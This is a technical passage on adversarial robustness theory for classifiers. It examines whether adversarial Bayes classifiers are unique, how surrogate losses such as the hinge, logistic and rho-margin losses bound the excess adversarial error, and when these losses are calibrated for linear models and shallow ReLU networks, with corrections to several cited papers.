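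In Frank's examples with classes of unequal weight, uniqueness often fails at only a few radii. It remains open why this happens and how general it is. With equal weights, the two constant classifiers always have the same error, so uniqueness fails wherever a constant classifier is optimal and some other classifier does worse.

### A distribution that defeats convex losses at every radius

One of Frank's examples is less reassuring. The inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and the label is +1 with probability 1/4 to the left of 0 and 3/4 to the right. The Bayes classifier is unique, with its threshold at 0.

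For ε up to 1/3, every threshold between −ε and ε is an adversarial Bayes classifier. The adversary can fool each one throughout a strip of width 2ε that contains 0, and outside the strip the classifier errs with probability 1/4, so its adversarial error is (1 + 3ε)/4. Above ε = 1/3, both constant classifiers are optimal. A classifier that alternates labels in fine stripes between −ε and ε can be fooled on every input between −2ε and 2ε, which raises the error to (1 + 6ε)/4. At ε = 0.1, the striped classifier has an error of 40%, against 32.5% for the thresholds. The thresholds are therefore not equivalent, and uniqueness fails for every ε > 0.

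The stripes barely increase the adversarial hinge risk. If the score is 1 above ε, −1 below −ε, and alternates between 1/100 and −1/100 on stripes in between, the risk at ε = 0.1 is 0.6515, while the minimum is 0.65.

In this example, the label probability is never closer to 1/2 than 1/4. Statisticians use this property, called bounded label noise or Massart's condition, to prove that learning needs fewer examples, but it doesn't keep the attacked labels away from a tie. For ε up to 1/4, an optimal attack slides the class −1 data between −2ε and 0 to the right by ε, and the class +1 data between 0 and 2ε to the left by ε. Both have density 3/8 and both land on the interval from −ε to ε, where the labels now tie exactly. The attack also moves the few oppositely labelled inputs outwards, where the other label is in the majority. At ε = 0.1, 15% of the data lands in the tied interval, and half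 of that is 7.5 points, exactly the excess error of the stripes. Frank points out that no optimal attack on this distribution has bounded noise.

The example depends on a coincidence. The densities are flat and equal in height, so the condition p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε) holds on a whole interval of thresholds. If the density of class +1 instead sloped slightly upwards to the right of 0, a single threshold would be strictly best for small ε, and convex losses would be consistent again. But the 15% of the data that was exactly tied would then be nearly tied, so a tiny excess hinge risk could still go with a large excess error, as with the weights of 51% and 49% earlier. In the 2025 paper on risk bounds, Frank calls the situations in which convex losses fail "rather atypical", which seems right for exact ties.

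### More than one dimension

On a line the boundary of a classifier is a list of points, and the first-order conditions cut the candidates down to a few. In higher dimensions the boundary is a curve or a surface, and the condition involves its shape. Suppose the +1 region is a disc of radius r in the plane. Enlarging it slightly rescues class +1 inputs on a circle of radius r − ε and gives up class −1 inputs on a longer circle of radius r + ε, so the densities there must satisfy

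p₁(r − ε)(1 − ε/r) = p₀(r + ε)(1 + ε/r).

For a general smooth boundary, each direction of curvature contributes factors of this kind. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) use the condition in this form for a heuristic argument and note that the regularity of the minimizers is not well understood in general. The solutions are surfaces, so we cannot list them and compare them one by one.

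The rule about short intervals also carries over only in part to higher dimensions. Frank shows that every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose +1 region is a union of ε-balls, and also to one whose −1 region is such a union. In one dimension, a single classifier can have both properties. It is not known whether this is possible in higher dimensions, and no general test for uniqueness is known.

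Morris and colleagues prove a weaker result for any dimension and any norm, assuming continuous densities that cross at a definite rate at the Bayes boundary. Within any bounded region, every adversarial Bayes classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the Bayes classifier, and within a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. So for small ε, two adversarial Bayes classifiers can disagree in that region only in a thin band around the Bayes boundary.

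Uniqueness can fail even when optimal classifiers disagree only in a thin band. In the example with label probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, all the competing thresholds lie within ε of 0. The theorem doesn't cover this example, because its densities jump at 0. The result still limits the excess error, because exact ties can occur only where optimal classifiers disagree, and the excess error of a minimizing sequence is at most half the tied share. Under the assumptions of Morris and colleagues, and leaving aside the far tails of the data, the excess adversarial error from using a convex loss is therefore at most of order √ε or ε, even if uniqueness fails.

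Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove a full uniqueness theorem for a softer adversary. They replace the hard limit ε with a penalty for moving an input, such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1, and let the classifier output probabilities. For two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, the optimal robust classifier is unique, except in the degenerate case where the optimal attack makes the classes overlap completely.

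Their theorem cannot extend to the hard limit as it stands. The distribution with label probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 has densities and connected supports, and for ε below 1/3, part of each class stays apart from the other, yet its adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique at any radius. The penalty (distance/ε)^p approaches the hard limit as p grows, so the non-uniqueness in this example comes from taking that limit. An adversary that can move inputs up to ε without penalty has no reason to prefer one of the tied thresholds over another.

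## How fast the adversarial error falls with the surrogate risk

Consistency guarantees that the adversarial error tends to its minimum if the surrogate risk does, but it does not bound the error when training stops 0.01 above the minimum surrogate risk. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, note that a surrogate is consistent if the excess error is bounded by some function of the excess surrogate risk that tends to zero as that risk does, however slowly. Bounds that shrink slowly are nearly useless, as Frank and Niles-Weed point out for logarithmic bounds. If the only guarantee were an excess error below 1/log(1/e), where e is the excess surrogate risk, halving this bound would require squaring e, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001.

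A surrogate risk bound is an explicit inequality of this kind.

### The bound without an adversary

Bartlett and colleagues built their bound from the function

Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*((1 + θ)/2).

If φ is consistent and C*(1/2) = φ(0), as for the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, then without an adversary

Ψ(excess error) ≤ e.

The proof first considers a single input, where a score of the wrong sign has excess 0-1 risk θ = |2η − 1|. The conditional surrogate risk of such a score is at least φ(0), so its excess surrogate risk is at least φ(0) − C*(η), which is Ψ(θ). Since C* is concave, Ψ is convex, and Jensen's inequality extends the bound to averages over inputs.

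| Loss | Ψ(θ) | Largest excess error if e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 1 point |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − α)² | θ² | 10 points |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14 points |
| Logistic | about θ²/2 for small θ | 14 points |

The hinge bound is linear in e, while the other three are of square-root type. Frongillo and Waggoner show that every consistent surrogate that is convex and piecewise linear has a linear bound, while a surrogate that curves everywhere (locally strongly convex, with a locally Lipschitz gradient) has a square-root bound at best. The curved losses usually make up for this during learning, because with n training examples their excess surrogate risk typically shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for piecewise linear losses. After taking the square root, both kinds guarantee an excess error of order 1/√n.

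A smooth surrogate can still have a linear bound instead of a square-root one. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a convex smooth surrogate with a linear bound for every prediction problem with finitely many answers, provided that a specially built rule turns scores into predictions. For two labels, it is enough to round off the hinge's corner, for example with the loss that equals 3/4 − α for margins α up to 1/2, (1 − α)² from there to 1, and 0 beyond. This loss is convex and smooth, and because it is linear around 0, its Ψ(θ) is at least θ/2. The excess error is then at most 2e with the usual sign rule.

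### A direct bound for the ρ-margin loss

With an adversary, no convex loss can have a bound that holds for every distribution, since none is consistent for every distribution. The ρ-margin loss does have one, and Frank and Niles-Weed prove it in three lines:

1. The C* of the ρ-margin loss is min(η, 1 − η), the same as for the 0-1 loss, so by the minimax theorem its smallest adversarial risk equals the smallest adversarial error.
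2. The ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the adversarial error of any f is at most its adversarial ρ-margin risk.
3. Subtracting the common minimum from both sides shows that the excess adversarial error is at most the excess adversarial ρ-margin risk.

The excess adversarial error is at most 1 times the excess surrogate risk for every distribution, norm and ε. No smaller constant works, because if every input has label +1, a constant score of −ρ has an excess adversarial error of 1 and an excess surrogate risk of 1. The value of ρ does not affect the constant, because multiplying f by a constant has the same effect as changing ρ.

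This argument requires two minima to be equal. The shifted sigmoid also has C*(η) = min(η, 1 − η), but it is below 1 at small negative margins, so the second line fails. Dividing the loss by φ(0) would fix the second line but break the first.

### Linear bounds from an optimal attack

Frank's 2025 paper on surrogate risk bounds covers the other losses. The bounds depend on how close an optimal attack brings the labels to a tie. As before, η′ is the probability of label +1 at an attacked input. Let

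K(t) = φ(0) − C*(1/2 − t),

the amount by which the best score beats a score of 0 when the label probability is t away from 1/2.

Suppose that under some attack that is optimal for φ, η′ is at least t away from 1/2 at almost every attacked input, and that K(t) is positive. Frank's Theorem 11 then states that for every function f,

excess adversarial error ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) · e / K(t),

where e is now the excess adversarial surrogate risk and (3 + √5)/2 is about 2.618. Without an adversary, the same bound holds with 1 in place of 2.618 and the condition applied to the data themselves.

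For an adversarially consistent loss, K(0) is positive, so t can be 0 and the bound holds for any distribution. For a convex loss, K(0) is 0, so t must be positive.

| Loss | Attacked labels | K(t) | Constant from Theorem 11 | No constant below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | any | 0.5 | 5.24 | 1 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | any | 0.231 | 11.3 | 2.16 |
| Hinge with slope 0.99 on the negative side | any | 0.005 | 524 | 100 |
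| Hinge | η′ ≤ 1/4 or η′ ≥ 3/4 | 0.5 | 5.24 | 1.5 |
| Logistic | η′ ≤ 1/4 or η′ ≥ 3/4 | 0.131 | 20 | 5.7 |
| Hinge | η′ ≤ 0.49 or η′ ≥ 0.51 | 0.02 | 131 | 25.5 |

For the near-hinge loss in the third row, an excess risk of 0.002 already makes the guarantee empty.

The last column comes from the example with two points that the adversary can move onto each other. The points have opposite labels and weights 1/2 + t and 1/2 − t, and the classifier gives them scores of 1/n and −1/n, with signs that match their labels. The adversarial error is 1, which is 1/2 + t above the best possible, while the excess surrogate risk tends to K(t) as n grows. The constant must therefore be at least (1/2 + t)/K(t). Frank leaves open whether 2.618 is optimal, but this example shows that a better proof could reduce it by a factor of at most 5.24. For the ρ-margin loss, the direct proof achieves the full reduction.

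In Frank's example for the condition on t, the inputs are uniformly distributed over two intervals, from −1 − δ to −δ and from δ to 1 + δ. The label is +1 with probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. If ε is at most δ, the adversary cannot move any input across 0. The function that takes the best score for probability 1/4 to the left of 0 and the best score for probability 3/4 to the right therefore has the same surrogate risk with and without the adversary. Leaving the data unchanged is then an optimal attack, so t is 1/4 and the constant for the hinge loss is 5.24.

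That guarantee holds only up to ε = δ. Beyond that, the adversary can create exact ties around 0, as in the earlier example without a gap, and no linear bound holds. The excess error of a minimizing sequence is at most half the tied share, which is small when ε is just above δ. For the hinge loss, this limit is then 0.75(ε − δ), or 0.75 percentage points if ε exceeds δ by 0.01.

### Where the 2.618 comes from

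Let x be an input with label +1 that the optimal attack moves to x′. The excess error splits into an attack part and a score part. The attack part is the error at the worst point of the ball around x minus the error at x′, so it is 0 or 1. The score part is the excess conditional 0-1 risk at x′. The excess surrogate risk splits in the same way. All the parts are nonnegative, and by the minimax theorem the averages of each pair over the data add up exactly to the corresponding excess risk.

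The bound without an adversary applies at x′, so the score part of the error is at most 1/K times the score part of the surrogate, where K is short for K(t). To bound the remaining attack part, Frank picks a threshold β > 0 with φ(β) = φ(0) − 0.382K and separates three regions.

- If f is wrong at x′, or right throughout the ball, the attack part of the error is 0. The constant 1/K is enough.
- If f scores at least β at x′ but errs elsewhere in the ball, the worst loss there is at least φ(0), while the loss at x′ is at most φ(β). The attack part of the surrogate is at least 0.382K, so the constant 1/0.382K, or 2.618/K, covers the error.
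- If f scores between 0 and β at x′ and errs elsewhere in the ball, the two losses may be almost equal, as in the counterexample with tiny scores. But f(x′) and −f(x′) are both below β, so the conditional risk at x′ is at least φ(β), which exceeds the minimum by at least 0.618K. This score part has to cover both parts of the error, which takes a constant of 1/K + 1/0.618K, again 2.618/K.

The number 0.382 is (3 − √5)/2, the value that makes the last two constants equal. The argument for label −1 is the same with the signs reversed. It sharpens the earlier proof using Markov's inequality, which gave a constant of 12 for the ρ-margin loss.

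### When the best adversarial error is zero

If some classifier has an adversarial error of 0, Frank's Theorem 12 shows that, for every loss with φ(0) > 0, the adversarial error is at most 1/φ(0) times the adversarial surrogate risk. The proof uses the comparison from the previous section. The constant 1/φ(0) is 1 for the hinge and exponential losses and about 1.44 for the logistic loss.

This is also the only case so far in which a practitioner could compute the guarantee from the surrogate risk. The smallest surrogate risk is generally unknown, and so is the excess, but here the smallest risk is 0, so the excess equals the risk. An adversarial logistic risk of 0.01 means an adversarial error of at most 1.44%, provided that the risk uses the true maximum of the loss over each ball rather than the largest value an attack found.

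### Convex losses with near-ties

Between these cases lie distributions on which convex losses are consistent although the attacked labels come arbitrarily close to a tie. Let p(t) be the share of attacked data with η′ closer than t to 1/2, under an optimal attack without exact ties. Such an attack exists whenever the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Let H be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below p, and let λ = Ψ⁻¹(e/6). For small e, Frank's Theorem 13 states that

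excess adversarial error ≤ 6λ + 6√(5.44 · H(λ) · ln(1/(2H(λ)))).

The first term is essentially the bound without an adversary. The second accounts for near-ties, and it goes to 0 as e does because H is continuous and H(0) = 0.

The proof uses the same three regions, but β now varies with η′ so that φ(β) is halfway between φ(0) and C*(η′). The constant at each attacked input then grows without limit as η′ approaches 1/2. Frank uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate these constants from the excess risk, which produces the square root. Frank calls the 1/6 in λ an artifact of the proof.

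The cruder bound from the previous section, which sets the near-ties aside, gives a better rate in some cases. The argument for Theorem 11 works for each attacked input separately, so its constant applies to the rest of the data, and for every t,

excess adversarial error ≤ (1/2 + t) p(t) + 2.618 e / K(t).

One then picks the t that minimizes the right side. If p(t) is at most kt for some constant k, then for the hinge loss, where K(t) = 2t, the best t gives a bound of about 1.62√(ke). Theorem 13 gives a bound of the same order except for an extra factor of √(ln(1/e)).

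The square-root rate is attained. Suppose that p(t) is about kt and that the adversary's best move is always towards the boundary. If we take the best score function and replace its scores wherever η′ is within t of 1/2 by fine stripes of tiny positive and negative values, the adversarial hinge risk rises by about kt² and the error by about kt/2. An excess risk of e can therefore come with an excess error of about ½√(ke). The hinge loss thus has a square-root rate with an adversary, although its bound is linear without one. For the logistic loss, the same two calculations give the cube root of e.

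### Two Gaussian classes

Frank illustrates Theorem 13 with two equally likely Gaussian classes on a line, with means μ₀ < μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ. If 2ε < μ₁ − μ₀, the optimal attack shifts each class by ε towards the other, leaving a gap of d = μ₁ − μ₀ − 2ε between the shifted means.

The preprint's example reverses this condition, writing μ₁ − μ₀ < 2ε, but its appendix has it right. If 2ε were larger than the distance between the means, shifting each class by the full ε would push the classes past each other, and the adversary would do better to stop where they coincide.

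The preprint's bound on the share of near-ties also needs a correction. It reads 16σ²t/d, which cannot be right, because a probability has no units and σ²/d is a length. Measuring the inputs in centimetres instead of metres would multiply the bound by 100. The correct version follows from two facts. For small t, the label probability η′ is within t of 1/2 on an interval that reaches about 4tσ²/d to each side of the midpoint. The density of the attacked data at the midpoint is at most 1/(√(2π)σ). Multiplying the density by the length of the interval gives

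p(t) ≤ 8σt/(√(2π) d) ≈ 3.2 σt/d.

This holds for all t if p is concave, which requires d ≤ 2σ/√3, about 1.15σ. The preprint gives the condition μ₁ − μ₀ ≤ √2σ, but its derivation contains a sign error. Neither mistake affects Theorem 13.

The guarantee weakens as the factor σ/d grows. As ε approaches half the distance between the means, d goes to 0 and more of the attacked data lies near a tie, until consistency fails at d = 0.

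For the earlier example with means 0 and 2 and σ = 1, the next table compares the optimal threshold at 1 with a striped function. The stripes cover an interval around 1 that is just wide enough to raise the adversarial hinge risk by 0.001.

| ε | Remaining gap d | Attacked data with η′ between 0.49 and 0.51 | Best adversarial error | Adversarial error with stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.8% | 30.9% | 33.6% |
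| 0.9 | 0.2 | 16% | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 95% | 49.6% | 69.4% |

At ε = 0.5 and e = 0.001, the bound with the cutoff t limits the excess error to 8.9 points, compared with the 2.7 points that the stripes achieve. Theorem 13 gives a bound of 80 points, although the excess error cannot exceed 69 points because the best error is 31%. Theorem 13 proves that a rate exists for every distribution of this kind, but its bound is too large to be useful for realistic values of e.

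The logistic loss does worse than the hinge here. With an excess logistic risk of 0.001, the stripes can be wide enough to raise the adversarial error at ε = 0.5 to 43%, 12 points above the best. Li and Telgarsky's theorem, which lets the threshold between the two labels vary, guarantees that some threshold for this function comes within 3.9 points of the best. Most of the excess error therefore comes from fixing the threshold at 0. The hinge with a rounded corner avoids the slower rate without changing the threshold, since its K(t) also shrinks in proportion to t.

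### Open questions about the rates

Nobody has characterized the data distributions whose optimal attacks keep η′ away from 1/2. Frank poses this as an open question for all cases except zero adversarial error, where η′ is always 0 or 1. The earlier distribution with label probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 on either side of 0 shows that bounded noise in the data does not guarantee that η′ stays away from 1/2.

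On a line, the first-order condition for a boundary suggests that bounded noise is rare. At a boundary point b with label +1 to its right, the densities satisfy p₁(b + ε) = p₀(b − ε), so the two labels are equally likely at b after both classes shift by ε towards it. If the densities are continuous and positive at those two points, η′ is also close to 1/2 near b. Bounded noise therefore requires either a gap in the data around the boundary, as in Frank's example with two intervals, or a jump in the densities. For smooth overlapping classes, a convex loss should therefore follow the slower rates of the Gaussian example.

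Without an adversary, losses with worse bounds tend to have risks that are easier to estimate from a finite sample, and the two effects roughly cancel. Frank notes that nobody has studied this trade-off under attack, where the hinge loss's linear bound becomes a square-root bound on Gaussian data. All of these bounds let f be any measurable function, and it is unknown whether they would improve on the existing bounds for restricted classes such as linear models or neural networks.

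## Calibration within linear models and shallow networks

The consistency theorems above assume the learner can use any measurable function. In practice, the learner chooses from a class H, such as linear models or networks of a fixed size. The scores available at an input x then depend on x, and so does the smallest conditional risk in H, written C*_H(x, η). The score at x also limits the scores at nearby points, where the adversary looks for errors.

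A surrogate is H-calibrated, or H-consistent, if it meets the earlier definition with the functions and the infima restricted to H.

### For linear models, the attack shifts a threshold

Bao and colleagues study the functions f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, for inputs of length at most 1 and Euclidean perturbations of radius ε < 1. As before, the adversary does best by moving x a distance ε in the direction −yw, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no allowed move lowers the margin by more than ε. The lowest margin in the ball is therefore y f(x) − ε, and the adversarial 0-1 loss is

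1 if y f(x) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

This is the ordinary 0-1 loss with its threshold moved from 0 to ε. (The ≤ reflects the strict convention for a score of 0.) In this class, the supremum-based surrogate for a non-increasing φ is likewise φ(y f(x) − ε), which is the margin loss φ evaluated at the unperturbed input and shifted right by ε.

The adversary no longer appears in the formulas. At an input x, the learner can reach any score from −‖x‖ to ‖x‖, and scores from −ε to ε are errors for both labels. If ‖x‖ ≤ ε, every score the learner can reach lies in this band, so every loss is trivially calibrated at x. If ‖x‖ > ε, a calibrated loss has to make the whole band strictly worse than the best score outside it.

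### Why convex losses fail here

When the two labels are equally likely, a convex margin loss has its lowest expected value at a score of 0, in the middle of the band. In two or more dimensions, a unit vector w perpendicular to x gives this score. So no convex margin loss is calibrated for unit-norm linear models, with or without a shift.

This failure is worse than the one over all measurable functions because even an exact minimizer of the conditional surrogate risk fails. Over all measurable functions, the zero function does not fail, and only near-minimizers with tiny scores of mixed sign do. A unit-norm linear function has slope 1, so whenever its score at x is 0, it also takes the scores ε and −ε inside the ball.

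### Which non-convex losses pass

The positive result of Bao and colleagues covers losses φ that are bounded, continuous and non-increasing, with φ(−α) > φ(α) for α between ε and 1. The conditional risk must also be quasi-concave in the score for every η, which means that it never falls and then rises again. Such a loss is calibrated for unit-norm linear models if and only if

φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α with ε < α ≤ 1.

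At a tie, scores at the edges of the band must be worse than every score beyond them. Quasi-concavity makes scores inside the band at least as bad as those at its edges.

The 2020 version of the paper required this inequality only at α = 1. Its definition of the smallest conditional risk minimized over inputs as well as functions, so it compared the scores at a short input with scores that are possible only at an input of length 1. At an input of length 0.3 the learner can't reach a score of 1, so a score of 0.3 must already give a lower conditional risk than a score of ε.

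| Loss | Formula | Calibrated for unit-norm linear models | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp with shift β | min(1, max(0, (1 − α + β)/2)) | β between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Sigmoid with shift β | 1/(1 + e^(α − β)) | every β > 0 | every β > 0 |
| Clipped squared hinge with shift β | min(1, max(0, 1 − α + β)²) | β from 0 to ε, and some small negative β | 0 to 0.1 and a little below |
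| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | ρ > ε | ρ > 0.1 |
| Hinge, logistic, squared | convex | never | never |

The range for the ramp is narrow because its expected loss at a tie starts to fall only when the score passes |1 − β|, and the flat part before that has to fit inside the band. For the ρ-margin loss, *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* mistakenly gives the condition ρ > 1. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the sum φ(α) + φ(−α) falls steadily from 1.8 at α = 0.1 to 1 at α = 0.5, so the inequality holds even though ρ < 1. The final version of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues has the correct condition, ρ > ε.

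### Convex losses under bounded label noise

The 2021 corrigendum by Bao and colleagues adds a positive result for convex losses. Suppose that |2η − 1| is at least some ξ > 0 at almost every input, so that the two labels are not close to equally likely. For a score α between −1 and 1, the conditional hinge risk is 1 − (2η − 1)α, which is linear in α. The best score therefore has the largest available magnitude, ‖x‖, and the sign of the more likely label. It lies outside the band whenever ‖x‖ > ε, so the hinge loss with any shift β ≥ 0 is calibrated for every ξ > 0.

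The logistic loss needs a stronger condition because its best score, log(η/(1 − η)), can fall inside the band. The score falls outside when ξ > tanh(ε/2). At ε = 0.1, this means η must lie outside the interval from about 0.475 to 0.525.

These are statements about single inputs, and even noise-free labels don't turn them into consistency, as a simulation below shows.

### An example with 1.2% and 10.4%

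Bao and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of loss with a two-dimensional example. They draw two Gaussian classes with means (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3) and standard deviation 0.142, then relabel as −1 every positive point with x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 0.25, about 2% of the data. A boundary through the origin misclassifies the relabelled points, but few other points lie near it. Moving the boundary towards the positive class classifies the relabelled points correctly but puts the boundary in a denser part of the data.

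For ε = 0.1, the linear classifier that minimizes a shifted ramp loss leaves 1.2% of the points within 0.1 of its boundary, where an adversary can push them across. The one that minimizes a shifted hinge loss leaves 10.4% there, so it is less robust, though its ordinary error is lower. These figures come from one distribution, constructed to bring out the contrast.

### Generalized linear models and one-layer networks

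Awasthi and colleagues study larger classes. A generalized linear model is g(w·x) + b, with g non-decreasing, ‖w‖ = 1 and |b| ≤ G. Setting g(z) = max(z, 0) gives a single ReLU unit. A one-layer ReLU network is a sum of terms u_j max(w_j·x, 0), with Σ_j |u_j| ≤ Λ and each ‖w_j‖ ≤ W.

Plain convex margin losses are not calibrated for any of these classes (for generalized linear models, when G is large enough), again because a score of 0 is optimal at a tie. Supremum-based convex losses need a separate argument for the ReLU unit, because its unit-norm weight prevents it from being 0 everywhere. At the input x = 0, the scores in the ball run from b to b + ε. The expected surrogate loss at a tie is ½φ(b) + ½φ(−b − ε), which by convexity is at least φ(−ε/2), and b = −ε/2 attains this bound. The scores of this optimal function run from −ε/2 to ε/2 in the ball, so the adversary can make it wrong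 for either label.

The calibrated losses come from a family that Bao and colleagues call quasi-concave even, meaning that φ(α) + φ(−α) is quasi-concave. This condition covers only η = 1/2 and does not guarantee that ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α) is quasi-concave at other values of η. The corrigendum gives a counterexample at η = 0.6, and both groups now require quasi-concavity for every η. The ramp, sigmoid and ρ-margin losses all meet this requirement.

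For a ReLU unit with G > 1 + ε, the plain ρ-margin loss is calibrated if and only if ε < ρ ≤ G. If ρ were ε or less, some scores within the adversary's reach would already have the lowest possible loss. If ρ were above G, a positive score would give a lower expected loss than a negative one even when −1 is slightly more likely, because the unit's score can rise to G + ‖x‖ but fall only to −G.

The supremum-based ρ-margin loss is calibrated for every symmetric class, meaning one that contains −f whenever it contains f. Linear models, ReLU networks of any depth and the class of all measurable functions are symmetric. The proof is short. Let s be the highest value that any f in H can guarantee throughout the ball around x. If s is not positive, every function in H errs for both labels at x and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise take η ≥ 1/2, and compare the conditional surrogate risks:

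- The best functions that are positive on the whole ball approach 1 − η(1 − φ(s)).
- A function that is negative on the whole ball has at least 1 − (1 − η)(1 − φ(s)).
- A function that takes both signs has exactly 1.

The first is strictly lowest when η > 1/2. At η = 1/2 it ties with the second, which is harmless because both labels are equally good.

The first version of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues could prove this for networks only when Λ is infinite, because it required uniform calibration, where one δ must work for all inputs. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* removes this restriction by letting δ depend on x and η. For unit-norm linear models, a continuous loss can be calibrated only in this weaker sense. When an input's norm is barely larger than ε, the best score and an unsafe score are almost equal, so the loss is almost the same at both, and no single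 δ works for all inputs.

### The claim that calibration is enough

Bao and colleagues stated in 2020 that calibrated losses are consistent, but Awasthi and colleagues showed that this is false for linear models under adversarial attack. Bao and colleagues then rewrote the whole paper as a corrigendum. It corrects the definition of calibration, redoes the simulations, and withdraws the statement about consistency because minimizability can fail.

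A linear model uses the same weight vector w for all inputs, so it usually can't be optimal at every input. Minimizing the surrogate then means accepting a higher loss on some inputs to lower it on others. This balance depends on the size of the losses, while the adversarial error only counts mistakes.

The counterexample puts the inputs evenly on the unit circle. Choose an angle σ between 0 and π and set ε = cos(σ/2). A classifier w that points in direction t is then safe on the +1 points within σ/2 of t and on the −1 points within σ/2 of the opposite direction. The labels are as follows:

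- from σ − π to σ, the label is always +1;
- from σ to π, it is −1 with probability 3/4 and +1 with probability 1/4;
- from π to π + σ, it is always −1.

The direction t = σ/2 is safe on the arc from 0 to σ, where every label is +1, and on the arc from π to π + σ, where every label is −1. No classifier can be safe on more of the circle than this, and every other direction misclassifies some of the points on its safe arcs. So σ/2 is the unique best direction, with an adversarial error of 1 − σ/π.

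The surrogate risk of a continuous margin loss φ, as a function of the direction t, has a slope at σ/2 of

(3/4π) · (φ(−ε) − φ(ε)).

If φ(−ε) is larger than φ(ε), as for the sigmoid or any other strictly decreasing loss, this is positive, so turning w back towards 0 lowers the surrogate risk. The turn improves margins on the noisy arc, where most labels are −1. It also moves a slice of that arc out of the adversary's reach, but it exposes an equally wide slice at the far end of the clean −1 arc. A quarter of the points in the noisy slice have label +1 and remain errors, so a small turn raises the adversarial error by a quarter of the turned angle, as a share of the full circle.

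A loss φ can be an exception only if φ(−ε) = φ(ε). To be an exception at every radius ε, φ must be even on [−1, 1]. But then it assigns the same loss to a classifier and its negation, so it fails on cleanly labelled data.

Awasthi and colleagues extend the result to supremum-based surrogates by observing that φ(α − ε) is again a continuous margin loss. This step has a gap because the argument fixes the loss and varies ε, but the shifted loss changes with ε. For the shifted loss, the condition becomes φ(−2ε) = φ(0). The ρ-margin loss satisfies this at every radius because it equals 1 at zero and at all negative margins, so the circle example does not refute the supremum-based ρ-margin loss.

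A distribution on two points is enough to show that minimizing the adversarial ρ-margin risk need not minimize the adversarial error. Let ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, with 60% of the data at (0.11, 0), 40% at (−1, 0), and every label +1. No w classifies both points correctly under attack. The lowest adversarial error is 40%, attained by w = (1, 0), which misclassifies only the lighter point. However, its margin on the heavier point exceeds ε by only 0.01, so its adversarial ρ-margin risk is 0.994. The lowest risk in the class is 0.64, attained by w = (−1, 0), which has an adversarial error of 60%. For another ε or ρ, it is enough to move the heavier point to a distance just above ε. The theorem is therefore correct for the ρ-margin loss too.

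### "No continuous surrogate is consistent"

Theorem 18 in the final version of the paper shows that, without assumptions on the distribution, no continuous margin loss φ(y f(x)) is adversarially consistent for the functions w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, and neither is the supremum-based form of any continuous, non-increasing φ. The abstract omits these restrictions and states that no continuous surrogate is consistent in the adversarial setting. Taken literally, this contradicts the theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed, who let the learner use any measurable function, since the ρ-margin loss is continuous and adversarially consistent for every distribution.

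The class's fixed scale matters more than its linearity. Suppose that H consists of continuous functions and contains c·f for every f in H and every c > 0. As c grows, the supremum-based ρ-margin loss of c·f falls to 0 wherever the worst margin of f is positive and stays at 1 elsewhere, so in the limit it equals the adversarial 0-1 loss of f. The lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk in H is therefore no higher than the lowest adversarial error in H. The direct bound for the ρ-margin loss then carries over to H, so the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk for every distribution. Linear models with weights of any length satisfy the assumption. In the two-point example, w = (100, 0) has a risk of 0.4 and picks the right point.

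Over all measurable functions, a plain margin loss, even the ρ-margin loss, is not consistent because it depends on f only at the data points. If the data have a density, giving f the wrong sign on a fine grid of points leaves the plain surrogate risk unchanged but lets the adversary fool f everywhere.

The convention for a score of 0 doesn't explain the conflict. Awasthi and colleagues use the strict convention, but neither counterexample depends on it, and the ρ-margin loss is consistent over all measurable functions under either convention. The scaling argument does depend on the strict convention. If a score of 0 means +1, the zero function classifies both points of the example correctly, and no sequence that minimizes the surrogate reaches it. Adding an intercept to the linear model removes the problem.

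### What the simulations found

Awasthi and colleagues tested the shifted losses on two distributions, estimating each risk from ten million samples and searching over a grid of directions. The first is the circle with σ = π/2, so ε is about 0.71. In the second, ε is 0.1, the positive class lies on the vertical segment x₁ = 0.109 with x₂ from 0 to about 0.99, and the negative class is its mirror image through the origin. The direction w = (1, 0) has a margin of 0.109 on every point, which exceeds ε, so its adversarial error is 0.

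| Loss | Calibrated | Adversarial error, circle (best 50.0%) | Adversarial error, segments (best 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, shift 0.2 | no | 52.6% | 7.8% |
| Logistic, shift 0.2 | no | 52.6% | 7.6% |
| Sigmoid, shift 0.2 | yes | 52.6% | 7.8% |
| max(0, ε/2 − α) | no | not tested | 1.1% |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.109 | yes | not tested | 0% |

The sigmoid is a clear example of a calibrated loss that is not consistent. On the circle, its direction is about 37 degrees from the best one, but the error is only 2.6 percentage points too high, because turning w in that direction makes few safe points unsafe. The segments are stronger evidence, because a perfect robust classifier exists for them and minimizing the sigmoid loss does not find it.

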